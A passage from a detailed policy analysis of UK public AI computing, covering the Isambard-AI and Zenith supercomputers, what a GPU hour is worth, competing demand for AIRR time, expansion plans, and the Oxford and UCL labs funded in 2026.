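Isambard-AI was built for AI from the start, while Zenith also has to serve simulation. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith* describes the machine as "uniquely bringing together simulation and AI". Simulation means calculating how a physical system changes over time, such as the flow of air around a wing or the melting of sea ice. It usually needs 64-bit arithmetic because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, whereas AI training gets by with 16 bits or fewer. The MI355X is fast at both kinds of arithmetic.

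Zenith's funding reflects the two purposes. Cambridge asks users to acknowledge both AIRR and the National Compute Resource, a programme that provides computing for science in general. Neither Cambridge nor UKRI has published how the two programmes share the machine. If the £16 million from DSIT paid for AIRR's part and GPU hours were divided in proportion to funding, AIRR would have 44% of Zenith, or 256 of the 576 GPUs, which would supply at most 2.24 million GPU hours a year. The lab's allocation would take nearly 90% of that and leave very little for other AIRR users, which is another reason to expect Isambard-AI to supply most of the lab's computing.

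### What a GPU hour delivers on each chip

A GPU hour on Zenith can do about two and a half times as much AI training as one on Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI's GH200 has a peak of 990 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. The peak of Zenith's MI355X can be estimated from Lux, a US government machine with more than 4,000 of them, which the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) rates at 20 exaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. That is about 5,000 teraFLOPS per GPU in 8-bit and half that, about 2,500, in 16-bit. Intel lists the 16-bit peak of Dawn's Max 1550 as about 830 teraFLOPS.

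A thousand GPU hours are 3.6 million seconds, so on a GH200 the maximum is:

3.6 × 10⁶ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The table gives the same calculation for the other chips, and for the 64-bit speeds that the machines reached in the TOP500 test.

| | GH200 (Isambard-AI) | Max 1550 (Dawn) | MI355X (Zenith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 96 GB | 128 GB | 288 GB |
| Peak 16-bit speed, teraFLOPS | 990 | about 830 | about 2,500 |
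| 1,000 hours at peak, 16-bit | 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP | 9.0 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 1,000 hours at 40% of peak | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Measured 64-bit speed, teraFLOPS | 43 | 19 | 60 |
| 1,000 hours at measured 64-bit speed | 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The row for 40% of peak probably overstates the performance of Dawn and Zenith. Programmers have spent longer tuning AI software for Nvidia's GPUs than for AMD's or Intel's, so a typical program is likely to reach a smaller share of peak on those. Even so, an hour on Zenith would do more computation than an hour on Isambard-AI at 40% of peak, as long as Zenith reached more than about 16% of its own.

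Memory can matter as much as speed. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, to store the parameter itself, its latest correction and some running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB, plus memory for the intermediate results of the calculation. The 112 GB fits easily on one MI355X but exceeds the GPU memory of one GH200, so on Isambard-AI the team has to split the model between GPUs or move part of it into the slower CPU memory. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 GB, which takes at least three nodes on Isambard-AI but only one on Zenith, where the eight GPUs can exchange data without using the network between nodes.

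UKRI does not appear to adjust for any of this when it awards small amounts of time. It offers 10,000 GPU hours on either machine in its Gateway notice, so successful applicants get much more computing on Zenith than on Isambard-AI. If UKRI also allocated the lab's hours without converting them, 2 million hours on Zenith would provide as much computing as about 5 million on Isambard-AI.

### Moving code between Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips

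Each manufacturer has its own software for programming its GPUs: CUDA for Nvidia, ROCm for AMD and oneAPI for Intel. A program written in CUDA does not run directly on AMD or Intel GPUs. How much work a research team must do to adapt its programs depends mainly on how much low-level code it has written itself.

Many AI researchers write very little chip-specific code. They use PyTorch, a free library that provides the standard parts of a neural network and passes the work to whichever manufacturer's software is present. PyTorch keeps Nvidia's name for the device, "cuda", on AMD chips, and according to Cambridge's guide to Zenith, code written for Nvidia GPUs "generally runs unchanged". Calleja wrote that his team was surprised at how easily Nvidia PyTorch programs ran on Dawn's Intel chips, with "acceptable" performance before any tuning. Both statements come from the centre that runs the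 machines, and "acceptable" is a modest claim, but that performance would still be good enough for small experiments.

Custom GPU code is harder to move. University of Cambridge slides from Dawn's early days recommend SYCLomatic, a free tool that translates CUDA into SYCL, an open standard that works on GPUs from all the main manufacturers. The tool is "supposed to do 80% to 90% of work". For a project with 20,000 lines of CUDA, that would leave 2,000 to 4,000 lines to convert by hand, probably the most difficult ones. The translated program then needs testing and tuning for speed, because the best way to arrange a calculation differs from chip to chip.

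Labs tasked with redesigning AI models are more likely than most to need such code, as the Apertus team did for its activation function. A lab working at both Bristol and Cambridge would have to write and maintain two versions.

Even a team that already uses Nvidia chips may not be able to run its existing software on Isambard-AI. The machine's Grace CPUs use the Arm design, while most servers have x86 processors from Intel or AMD, and software compiled for x86 does not run on Arm. BriCS warns that this includes ready-made Conda environments, the bundles of Python packages that many researchers copy from machine to machine. The team has to find or build Arm versions, which may take minutes for a popular package but can take days for an obscure one.

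Zenith has x86 processors, so it avoids that problem but has others. PyTorch's usual tool for starting a job on several GPUs, torchrun, works there only within a single node because communication between nodes fails, so researchers have to start multi-node jobs another way. This is a minor problem, normal for a new machine, and Cambridge may well fix it.

Using two kinds of chip can also complicate the research. If a lab tested a new training method at Cambridge and the standard one at Bristol, a difference in speed might come from the chips or their software rather than the method. It is safest to run both tests on the same machine, which for large runs is likely to be Isambard-AI.

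## What the computing time is worth in pounds

The UK government said the computing time was "worth tens of millions of pounds" but gave no calculation, and EPSRC put no price on the hours in the call. Renting the six-year total of 12 million GPU hours commercially would cost about £25 million at 2026 prices. Providing them costs the government roughly £11 million to £23 million.

### No published price for an AIRR hour

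UKRI presumably has an internal price for computing time, because it needs one to apply the subsidy rules. Under the *AI open access call*, free computing can make up at most 70% of the total cost of an industrial research project at a small company, and the company has to fund the rest. The limit falls to 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. UKRI applies the same limits to small companies in its guidance for the Gateway route. Large companies can also apply through that route, with limits of 50% for industrial research and 25% for experimental development.

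The value UKRI puts on a GPU hour affects how much a company must pay. If a small firm wins 210,000 GPU hours for industrial research and UKRI values each hour at £1, the computing is worth £210,000, so the whole project must cost at least £300,000 and the firm pays £90,000. At £2 an hour, the firm pays £180,000. Neither document gives the hourly value. The lab did not need it, because universities are exempt from the limits.

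Other announcements do not give a price either. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued start-ups' access to AIRR at around £20 million a year. In April 2026 the government repeated its earlier phrase, promising start-ups compute "worth tens of millions of pounds" over the year, with up to 1 million GPU hours each (UK government, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*). Neither source gives the total number of hours. One part of AIRR does have a budget in pounds. Under the UK government's *Cloud access call*, about 20 small companies could each get up to £400,000 in credits, but these are for commercial cloud services and do not show what an hour at Bristol is worth.

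### Renting the same hours

The GH200 chips in Isambard-AI contain H100 GPUs, so H100 rental prices are the closest guide. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines prices from large cloud companies, smaller GPU specialists and online marketplaces with a survey of contracts. The index was $2.80 per GPU hour in March 2026, when the government announced the lab. At that price, 12 million hours would cost $33.6 million. That is £25.2 million at $1.335 to the pound, the rate implied by Global Government Forum's conversion of the lab's funding.

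Prices were similar in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an hourly price of $2.74 for completed rentals from the GPU specialists in mid-October, which would make the lab's hours worth £24.6 million. The median advertised rate was higher, at $3.53, but a customer wanting 2 million hours a year could probably negotiate, so the price of completed rentals is the better guide. The exchange rate matters less. In January, w.media's *UK Gov’t to invest £36 million to increase Cambridge supercomputer’s capacity* (2026) converted £36 million to US$49 million, and at that rate the lab's hours would be worth £24.2 million.

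Individual listings vary far more. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists a GH200 for as little as $2.29 and one version of the H100 for as little as $0.158. Offers that cheap are probably for single GPUs, or for time that the provider can take back at short notice, and a large training run needs hundreds of connected GPUs. Slides from ExCALIBUR (2024), a UK programme on software for very large supercomputers, put the price of eight H100s on Amazon's cloud at about $100 an hour, or $12.50 each. The lab's hours would cost £112 million at that rate, but that rate was more than three times SemiAnalysis' index at the time.

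| Price used | US$ per GPU hour | 12 million hours, £ million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 13.0–17.5 | SemiAnalysis |
| Contracts, April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 18.9–24.3 | SemiAnalysis |
| Lowest GH200 listing | 2.29 | 20.6 | GPUTable |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | 24.6 | EconoTimes |
| Composite index, March 2026 | 2.80 | 25.2 | SemiAnalysis |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | 3.53 | 31.7 | EconoTimes |

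The contract prices, which appear to be for one-year terms, understate the cost of a useful hour, because the customer pays for every hour whether or not the GPUs are busy. If the lab rented GPUs at $2.40 an hour, the middle of the April range, and used them 65% of the time, each useful hour would cost $3.69 and the total would be £33 million. AIRR deducts only the hours a job occupies, so its time is more like on-demand rental, where the customer pays by the hour without a commitment.

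The value also depends on the date used. The middle of SemiAnalysis' contract range fell from nearly $3 in late 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models and for open models, and to AI companies spending newly raised capital. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April. Five months before the announcement, the 12 million hours would have cost less than £20 million on contract.

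The lab's hours also run until 2032, and ageing chips usually get cheaper to rent. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI had slipped to 15th in the TOP500 ranking by November 2026. Between late 2023 and March 2026, contract prices for the H100 fell by about 9% a year on average, and the composite index by about 30%. If the price started at $2.74 and fell by 10% a year, the six years of hours would be worth £19.2 million, or £12.1 million if it fell by 30% a year.

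But some of the hours will probably come from newer chips. The grant for Isambard-AI ends in December 2029, with an option for one more year, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*. At 2 million hours a year, about 4.7 million of the lab's hours fall after that date and would have to come from an extended Isambard-AI or another machine. SemiAnalysis' index for the B200, a later Nvidia GPU, was $3.68 an hour in April 2026. With those 4.7 million hours at the B200 price and the rest at $2.74, the total would be £27.9 million. This assumes neither price falls, so it is probably too high.

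### What the hours cost the government

Isambard-AI cost £225 million. The University of Bristol document describes a grant for the hardware, software and site, and for five years of operation, including utilities, security and staff. It does not state the size of the grant, so it is unclear whether the £225 million includes all the running costs.

If all 5,448 GPUs ran continuously for five years, they would supply 238.6 million GPU hours at £0.94 each. Real machines have idle time, which raises the cost of each hour used. *Ownership vs Rental*, Igoe's cost model for a national GPU cluster in Ireland, assumes that the GPUs are in use 65% of the time. The UK government gives a broader figure of about £350 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. The table spreads each sum over five years of use.

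| Costs counted | GPUs always in use | In use 80% of the time | In use 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| £225 million, Isambard-AI: cost per hour | £0.94 | £1.18 | £1.45 |
| 12 million hours | £11.3 million | £14.1 million | £17.4 million |
| £350 million, both machines: cost per hour | £1.23 | £1.54 | £1.90 |
| 12 million hours | £14.8 million | £18.5 million | £22.8 million |

The figures for both machines are a little low, because UKRI withdrew Dawn from the Gateway route less than three years after its first users started. The figures for Isambard-AI alone could also be low, because the £225 million may not include electricity. At an assumed 20p per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add 18p to the cost of each GPU hour, or £2.2 million for the lab's 12 million hours.

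Commercial rental costs more because the owner has to earn a return for investors, pay sales staff and cover the risk of idle machines. The owner can also charge more when GPUs are scarce. The government needs no profit from Isambard-AI, whose costs did not rise with the market in 2026. In October 2025, before the shortage, an hour of commercial rental on contract cost between £1.09 and £1.46, about the same as an hour on Isambard-AI. Much of the price gap therefore comes from the shortage, and the gap could close again.

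Neither method measures what the government gives up by supplying the lab. The machine is already paid for, so the extra spending is little more than electricity. The larger loss is to other researchers, who cannot use the same hours.

Salmon reports that a government-commissioned study put the return to the country on the UK's AI compute investments at £6 for every £1 of public money. At that rate, a cost of £14.1 million would bring a return of about £85 million. But the ratio is an average over very different projects, and a single lab doing high-risk research could return far more or nothing.

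### Computing time compared with cash

Computing priced at £25 million may be worth less to a lab than £25 million in cash. In the first 18 months, the lab's 3 million GPU hours would be worth £6.2 million at $2.74 each, slightly more than the £6 million that EPSRC offered for research. A new lab given the combined £12 million in cash would be unlikely to spend half of it on GPUs while it was still hiring. It would probably want more engineers, and it cannot use AIRR time to pay them.

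The lab also has to use whichever chips AIRR has, and the government can move the hours to another date. Commercial providers usually charge less for time they can interrupt, so the full on-demand price overstates what the hours are worth.

In other ways, the computing time is worth more than its rental price. Cloud services normally carry 20% VAT, which universities generally cannot reclaim on grant-funded research, so £24.6 million of rental would cost them £29.6 million. If the lab charged that to its research grants, EPSRC would pay 80% and the host institutions would have to pay the other £5.9 million. A public body also usually has to run a competition before signing a contract of that size, which can take months. Even with the money, the lab would have struggled to find on-demand H100s in spring 2026.

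AIRR's service includes expert support, which a cloud customer may have to buy separately or provide from its own staff. The support could be valuable to a lab with unusual model designs, though its worth depends on how much of the team's time the lab gets.

An allocation in hours also protects the lab from price rises. At the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range of contract prices, £400,000 would have bought about 314,000 H100 hours in October 2025 but only 227,000 in March 2026. The companies in AIRR's cloud pilot bear that risk because their credits are in pounds, but they can choose among approved providers and would get more hours if prices fell.

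If a lab uses all its hours, the VAT, procurement and support probably outweigh the restrictions, and £25 million is a fair or slightly low valuation. A lab that used only half of them would get about half the value.

### Compute as a share of the original offer

If the computing is valued at £24.6 million, the original offer included about 62p of computing for every £1 of cash, and computing made up 38% of a package worth nearly £65 million. Valued at what it costs to provide, the computing comes to between 28p and 57p per £1 of cash.

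The computing time is worth the £20 million that "tens of millions" implies if a GPU hour is worth $2.23. Rental prices in 2026 were mostly above that. The cost of provision reaches £20 million if the GPUs are idle about 26% of the time across both machines, or about 43% of the time on Isambard-AI alone. If officials meant any sum of £10 million or more, the claim holds by either method.

The phrase cannot be an annual figure, because 2 million hours would be worth £20 million only if each cost £10 ($13.35), which is more than even Amazon charged in 2024. A six-year value of £50 million or more is also too high at H100 prices, since it would require a price of $5.56 an hour, which SemiAnalysis' index last exceeded in early 2024. The government's claim is therefore reasonable as a six-year total at 2026 rental prices, but the total is much closer to £20 million than to £50 million.

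## Other users of the same supercomputers and the planned expansion

The lab shares AIRR with university researchers, small companies and other parts of government. Most of these users get computing time for a year or less and then have to apply again. They also face growing competition. In the three months to June 2026, start-ups alone asked for more computing time than Isambard-AI could supply in a year.

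### The other routes to AIRR time

Two routes are open to applications all year. Gateway, the smallest, gives each project up to 10,000 GPU hours, and UKRI makes these awards in fortnightly batches. Rapid Access gives small and medium-sized businesses 20,000 GPU hours to develop a product that is not yet on sale. UKRI reviews Rapid Access applications weekly and aims to give successful companies access within two weeks of applying. On either route, a project that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for 50% more.

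Larger awards come through calls with a deadline. The Innovator route, which closed in January 2026, was for teams that had outgrown Gateway. If a team had never used Gateway, UKRI (2025) treated the first month as a trial and held back the full award until the team showed its work was feasible at scale. The AI for Science call closed in December 2025, according to *AI Research Resource Compute Opportunity*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge. The *AI open access call* followed in summer 2026. It covered the same scientific fields and part of the Innovator route's remit, with a higher maximum.

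The table's last column shows how many GPUs a project would keep busy if it won the maximum allocation and spread its hours evenly.

| Route | GPU hours per project | Period | Average GPUs at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 34 |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 228 |
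| Open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 320 or 160 |
| The lab's guarantee | 2 million a year | 6 years | 228 |

The lab's rate of GPU use is high, but the largest AI for Science projects could match it, and a six-month project with the open access maximum could exceed it by 40%. The lab's allocation is unusual because it lasts six years. It totals 12 million GPU hours, about 50% more than the entire budget of either call. Each call had about 8 million hours to share among all its winners, enough for eight AI for Science projects or five open access projects at the maximum award.

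The closest comparison is the Turing AI Pioneer fellows' three-year allocation, which also averages up to 2 million hours a year but is shared among all the fellows.

Applicants to the large calls also depend partly on luck. Reviewers sort applications into three tiers. UKRI gives hours to the top tier first, using a partly random draw if there are not enough, and then to the middle tier until the hours run out. In the open access call, applicants each reviewed up to five of one another's proposals, and anyone who failed to return the reviews lost their own chance of an award. The lab only has to pass its stage gate, but other groups that need computing for several years have to go through this process repeatedly, which makes it hard to hire people for experiments that may never get machine time.

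The large calls were also mainly for applying AI to other sciences, such as fusion, materials and medicine. A team that wanted to redesign AI itself had to apply under the heading of AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms. Without the guarantee, the lab would have had a weaker case for large amounts of AIRR time than a group using AI to design a reactor.

### Demand from start-ups

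Start-ups have a separate route through the Sovereign AI Fund, a government-backed venture fund that invests in British AI companies and can give them up to 1 million GPU hours each. In its first three months, the scheme received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply at most 47.7 million GPU hours in a year, so the requests equal about 17 months of its full capacity. The average request was about 335,000 hours, or two months of the compute guaranteed to the lab.

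These requests overstate what the companies would pay for. Renting 67 million hours at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour would cost about £138 million, and many applicants would presumably ask for less if they had to pay. The fund also published the figures to promote its own scheme, without saying how many applications it had approved. Even so, if only a third of the requested hours went to good projects, those projects would use nearly half of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum.

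The fund announced in June 2026 that it was doubling the AIRR time for its start-ups, but it did not give the number of hours. Digital Watch valued the start-ups' access at around £20 million a year, which is worth about 10 million GPU hours at $2.74 an hour. That valuation appears to predate the doubling. If it does, the start-ups now have around 20 million hours a year, ten times the lab's guarantee and about two-fifths of Isambard-AI's maximum. This is a rough estimate, and it would be higher if the valuation used the cost of provision instead of the rental price.

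### What London Economics found

The first evaluation of AIRR covers its construction and early operation. London Economics surveyed users for it and counted 414 projects from 43 universities, which were the heaviest users, according to Salmon. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for government infrastructure. A large majority of surveyed users thought the benefits were worth the time and effort of getting access. About two-fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

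The survey answers are weak evidence of AIRR's effect, because recipients of free computing have reason to praise it, and some would have done the same work on other machines. The number of projects is more reliable evidence, and it helps explain why capacity was sufficient during the period studied. If all 414 had been the size of a Gateway project, they would have used 4.1 million GPU hours, less than a tenth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Some were certainly larger, but Isambard-AI still had ample spare capacity.

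Spare capacity had begun to shrink by the time the consultants finished. They wrote that demand indicators were "starting to already appear constrained by system capacity", which they attributed particularly to the Sovereign AI Fund's allocations. The lab's hours therefore began just as spare capacity was running out.

Most of the evidence on AIRR comes from a small group of consultants working for the department that runs it. In December 2025, DSIT awarded London Economics a £214,422.50 contract to develop a way of measuring the benefits of AI computing (DSIT, 2025). The companion report with the estimated return of £6 for every £1 was probably written under that contract. London Economics also worked with Technopolis on the survey used for the national demand forecast. The consultancy that judged AIRR a success has therefore also worked on the case for expanding it, though this does not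 make the findings wrong.

### The forecast of future demand

Technopolis estimated that the UK needs 33 to 40 billion H100 hours of AI computing a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031, according to Salmon's summary. Demand would grow roughly thirtyfold in five years, faster than the government plans to expand AIRR.

The totals imply more electricity than UK data centres seem likely to use. Supplying 33 billion hours in a year would take 3.8 million H100s running continuously. At Isambard-AI's rate of about 0.9 kilowatts per GPU, they would draw roughly 3.5 gigawatts. The UK government's 2025 roadmap described 6 gigawatts as three times the country's data centre capacity at the time, which implies a capacity of about 2 gigawatts. Data centres abroad could meet some of the demand, and the estimate may include computing that people want but cannot get. The 2031 figure would need more than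 110 gigawatts with today's chips, while the government forecast a need for at least 6 gigawatts by 2030. Chips will become more efficient, but a gap that large suggests that the 2031 figure is not a realistic guide to what anyone will build.

The estimate that national facilities meet about 15% of demand does not fit the totals either. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion GPU hours is nearly 5 billion, a hundred times Isambard-AI's maximum. The percentage more likely applies to the survey respondents than to the whole country.

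The respondents were not a random sample. In their questionnaire, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, Technopolis and London Economics asked how respondents got their computing and how their needs would change. The trade association techUK circulated it through *High-performance computing for AI*, an open invitation to anyone who used or expected to use high-performance computers. People with a strong interest in public computing were the most likely to reply, which probably explains the bias towards users of the national machines. Almost half of the respondents also used local or private clusters, so a shortage on AIRR would not leave everyone without a machine.

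Technopolis also looked at five years of academic publications and found that references to AI had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. The consultants concluded that future demand would spread across many subjects. However, a paper that mentions AI may have used hardly any computing, and fields that start from a low base can grow quickly in percentage terms.

In its roadmap, the government promised "Big bets over small wins" in allocating computing capacity and said it would not spread that capacity thinly. The lab fits this policy well, although its 2 million hours a year could instead support 200 Gateway projects, many of them for people who had never used a supercomputer.

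### What is running, contracted and planned

In July 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS, at a cost of more than £1 billion. Little of the new capacity was running in December 2026.

| Status | Project | Size or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Isambard-AI and Zenith | about 27 AI exaFLOPS |
| Pilot | Cloud credits for about 20 small companies | up to £8 million |
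| Contracted | Hardware from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai | £146.8 million |
| Planned | Another AIRR supercomputer, with several kinds of chip | host site not chosen in July 2026 |
| Planned | A permanent AIRR cloud service | part of the £1 billion programme |
| Planned, outside AIRR | National supercomputer in Edinburgh | up to £750 million, due in 2027 |

The estimate of 27 AI exaFLOPS for the running machines combines Isambard-AI's 21 with about 6 for Zenith. The Zenith figure counts its 576 GPUs at 8-bit precision with sparse calculation, the same basis used for Isambard-AI. AIRR has therefore reached between 6% and 7% of the 2030 target.

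The budget also requires computing to become much cheaper. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or £10.7 million per AI exaFLOP. Spending £1 billion on the remaining 399 would allow £2.5 million for each, less than a quarter as much. Newer chips will close part of that gap, and a change in counting could close more. The roadmap does not specify the precision of an AI exaFLOP, so the government could count future machines at 4 bits and reach 420 with far less training capacity than people would expect from that total.

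Much of the money will arrive late. The government expected annual investment to rise to over £300 million in 2029. A machine bought that year would probably open near the end of the decade, when the lab's grants would have about two years left.

#### The next AIRR machine and the cloud pilot

In July 2026 the government was still looking for a site for the next AIRR supercomputer, according to DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* (2026). "Heterogeneous" means the machine will combine different kinds of chip. Even at Isambard-AI's unusually fast pace, a site chosen at the end of 2026 would not have a working machine until the second half of 2028.

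The cloud service is further along, but only as a pilot. The UK government opened applications on 17 July 2026, the day the open access call closed, and gave companies one week to apply. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre in Cheshire, is running the pilot and expected to start setting up projects in August. At $2.74 an hour, the maximum of £8 million in credits would buy about 3.9 million GPU hours, nearly twice the lab's annual guarantee. The lab cannot use these credits, but it could benefit if companies use commercial machines instead of applying for time at Bristol.

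#### The British chip contracts

On 7 December 2026, the government announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) describes the deal as an advance market commitment, in which the government agrees to buy a product early so that its makers are guaranteed a first customer. Fractile's founder said the company was contributing to AIRR's next generation of computing, and Lumai's chief executive said the government had chosen its Iris servers for AIRR. The planned mixed-chip supercomputer seems likely to use at least some of this hardware.

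The contracts serve industrial policy as much as research. The government has also invested in two of the companies through the Sovereign AI Fund, OLIX in August and Fractile in November. Their products are still unproven in the market, and researchers will need software that works on them. Custom GPU code could be even harder to move to these chips than to AMD's or Intel's. The hardware might be very useful to a lab studying how chip design and model design affect each other.

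#### Edinburgh

The Edinburgh machine is part of the same national plan but is not part of AIRR. It will replace ARCHER2, the national supercomputer for scientific simulation, and the government wants it to handle AI work too. Salmon notes that Labour and the previous Conservative government have argued at length over whether its funding was ever in place. The lab's guarantee covers only AIRR, so its researchers would have to apply separately for time in Edinburgh.

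### Who gives way if the machines are full

The published figures allow a rough budget for Isambard-AI in the year from August 2026:

- start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI Fund: about 20 million GPU hours, on the estimate above;
- the open access call: up to 8 million;
- the lab's guarantee: 2 million;
- the Turing AI Pioneer fellows: up to 2 million in an average year.

These come to 32 million GPU-hours. If Isambard-AI's GPUs are in use 80% of the time, the machine supplies about 38 million, which leaves 6 million for everyone else, including Gateway, Rapid Access and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Zenith can take some of the smaller projects. The largest item is the least certain, so the real margin could be much wider, or zero.

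New applicants are likely to lose out before existing grant holders. UKRI already limits new Gateway awards according to how many projects are active and how busy the machines are, and it does not automatically reconsider failed applications. It can also offer fewer hours in its next large call without breaking existing commitments. Both measures are easier than taking hours from a lab that already has a grant, and taking all of that lab's hours would free only about 4% of Isambard-AI.

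The lab's position is weaker against the Sovereign AI Fund and the AI Security Institute. The government promised both dedicated access in the roadmap, and each decides how to use its share. Their needs are also likely to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £60 million for the fund and £120 million for the institute in October. The lab did not exist when the government wrote the roadmap, and its guarantee comes from a funding call that lets the government put other work first. The published terms do not rank the lab above or below the start-ups.

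An outright cut in the first 18 months therefore seems unlikely, but delays seem plausible. When the machine is busy, a job that needs 500 GPUs at once has to wait until 9% of Isambard-AI is free. The lab could wait days to start a large run, then wait again after each 24-hour job. If the operator reserved a block of GPUs for the lab at an agreed time, that would solve the problem, but the call did not promise a reservation.

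The risk is greater for the 4.7 million hours that fall after Isambard-AI's current funding ends in December 2029. If the expansion is on time, those hours will be a tiny share of a much larger system's capacity. If it is late, the lab will depend on an extension for Isambard-AI, which will by then be more than four years old and which every other AIRR user will also need.

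## The Oxford and UCL labs that won the funding

The competition was for one lab, but UKRI announced two winners on 23 June 2026. David Barber of UCL leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), and Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD). The two labs share up to £60 million over six years, 50% more than the £40 million in the call.

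Each lab will still get less than a single winner would have. Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, puts BOLD's government funding at £30 million, which leaves up to £30 million for SOFAIR. UKRI is initially providing about £8 million to each lab, close to the £7.9 million in the call for the first research grant and doctoral training combined. The whole reduction therefore falls on the later grant.

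| | One lab, as planned in March | Each lab, from June |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | up to £7.9 million | about £8 million |
| After the assessment | up to £32 million | up to about £22 million |
| Total | up to £40 million | up to about £30 million |

Spread over five years, £22 million is £4.4 million a year, compared with £6.4 million in the original plan.

### The autumn assessment

About £44 million of the £60 million depends on the stage gate, which UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026. UKRI wanted evidence of "early progress and robust plans" before it confirmed the rest. No result appears to be public as of early December. The decision may not be late, since EPSRC's original timetable allowed until the start of February 2027. If only one lab passed, total spending would be about £38 million, slightly less than the government first offered for a single lab.

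The labs had little time to make progress. BOLD held its launch event at the start of September and accepted applications for its most senior research posts, the BOLD Fellows, until the 15th. The Fellows are supposed to help set the lab's scientific direction, but few can have started before BOLD had to prepare its plans for the assessors. The assessment must therefore rest mostly on the existing research groups' records and proposals.

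The uncertainty probably affects recruitment too. The University of Oxford advertised for the Fellows with a salary of £65,336 to £84,663 and a contract of only 12 months. It gave no reason for the short term, but it does not yet know whether it will receive the other £22 million, so it has reason to avoid longer commitments. A senior researcher with offers from companies might well hesitate to accept a one-year post.

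### Whether each lab has two million GPU hours a year

UKRI did not say in its June announcement how many GPU hours either lab would get. The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* describes the computing for both labs as "worth tens of millions of pounds", the same phrase officials had used for one lab in March. The phrase could refer to one allocation or two.

In its Fellows advert, the University of Oxford says BOLD has "3M GPU hours on Isambard for the first 1.5 years", an average of 2 million hours a year. That matches what EPSRC attached to the first research grant in the call. BOLD therefore seems to have the full allocation meant for one lab, even though its maximum cash funding is a quarter lower. The advert also shows that these hours are on the Bristol machine, which the call did not specify.

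SOFAIR's allocation does not appear to have been published. It is most likely also 3 million hours over 18 months, because SOFAIR applied under the same call and received about the same initial funding. The University of Oxford's job advert gave the 3 million figure when describing BOLD's own resources and did not mention sharing, though the hours could be a pool for both labs.

The table gives the combined use of Isambard-AI in three cases, as a share of the 47.7 million GPU hours it could supply if it ran nonstop for a year.

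| Case | GPU hours a year, both labs | Average number of GPUs | Share of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs share one allocation | 2 million | 228 | 4.2% |
| SOFAIR has half as much as BOLD | 3 million | 342 | 6.3% |
| Each lab has its own 2 million | 4 million | 457 | 8.4% |

In the first case, an equal split would give each lab 1 million GPU hours a year, or 114 GPUs on average. In the last case, the two labs would use up to 24 million GPU hours over six years, and providing the computing would cost the government twice as much.

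A second full allocation would also leave less time for other users. The previous section's rough budget for Isambard-AI left about 6 million hours a year for small projects and the AI Security Institute, after existing commitments including one lab. SOFAIR's 2 million would reduce that to about 4 million. Some of SOFAIR's work could run on Zenith, since the University of Cambridge is a partner in the lab, but Zenith is much smaller.

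Neither lab has a firm public figure for the years after the first grant, and UKRI has not published revised terms for two labs.

### SOFAIR and models for ordinary hardware

SOFAIR aims to produce open-source models that have new architectures and run on widely available hardware. An architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside a model. Barber argues that today's systems share faults such as inaccurate answers partly because their architectures are similar. He also directs a national research hub on generative AI, according to Gen AI Hub's *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*. SOFAIR's partners are the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh, and its researchers come from computer science, mathematics, statistics and neuroscience.

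The government was cautious about the hardware, which it wrote "could include ordinary consumer computers". The University of Edinburgh includes them without the "could".

Memory is usually the main obstacle to running a large model on a home computer. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 35 GB if compressed to 4 bits. Many home computers have 16 GB or 32 GB. A model with 7 billion parameters fits, since it takes 14 GB at 16 bits or 3.5 GB at 4 bits, but it is usually less capable.

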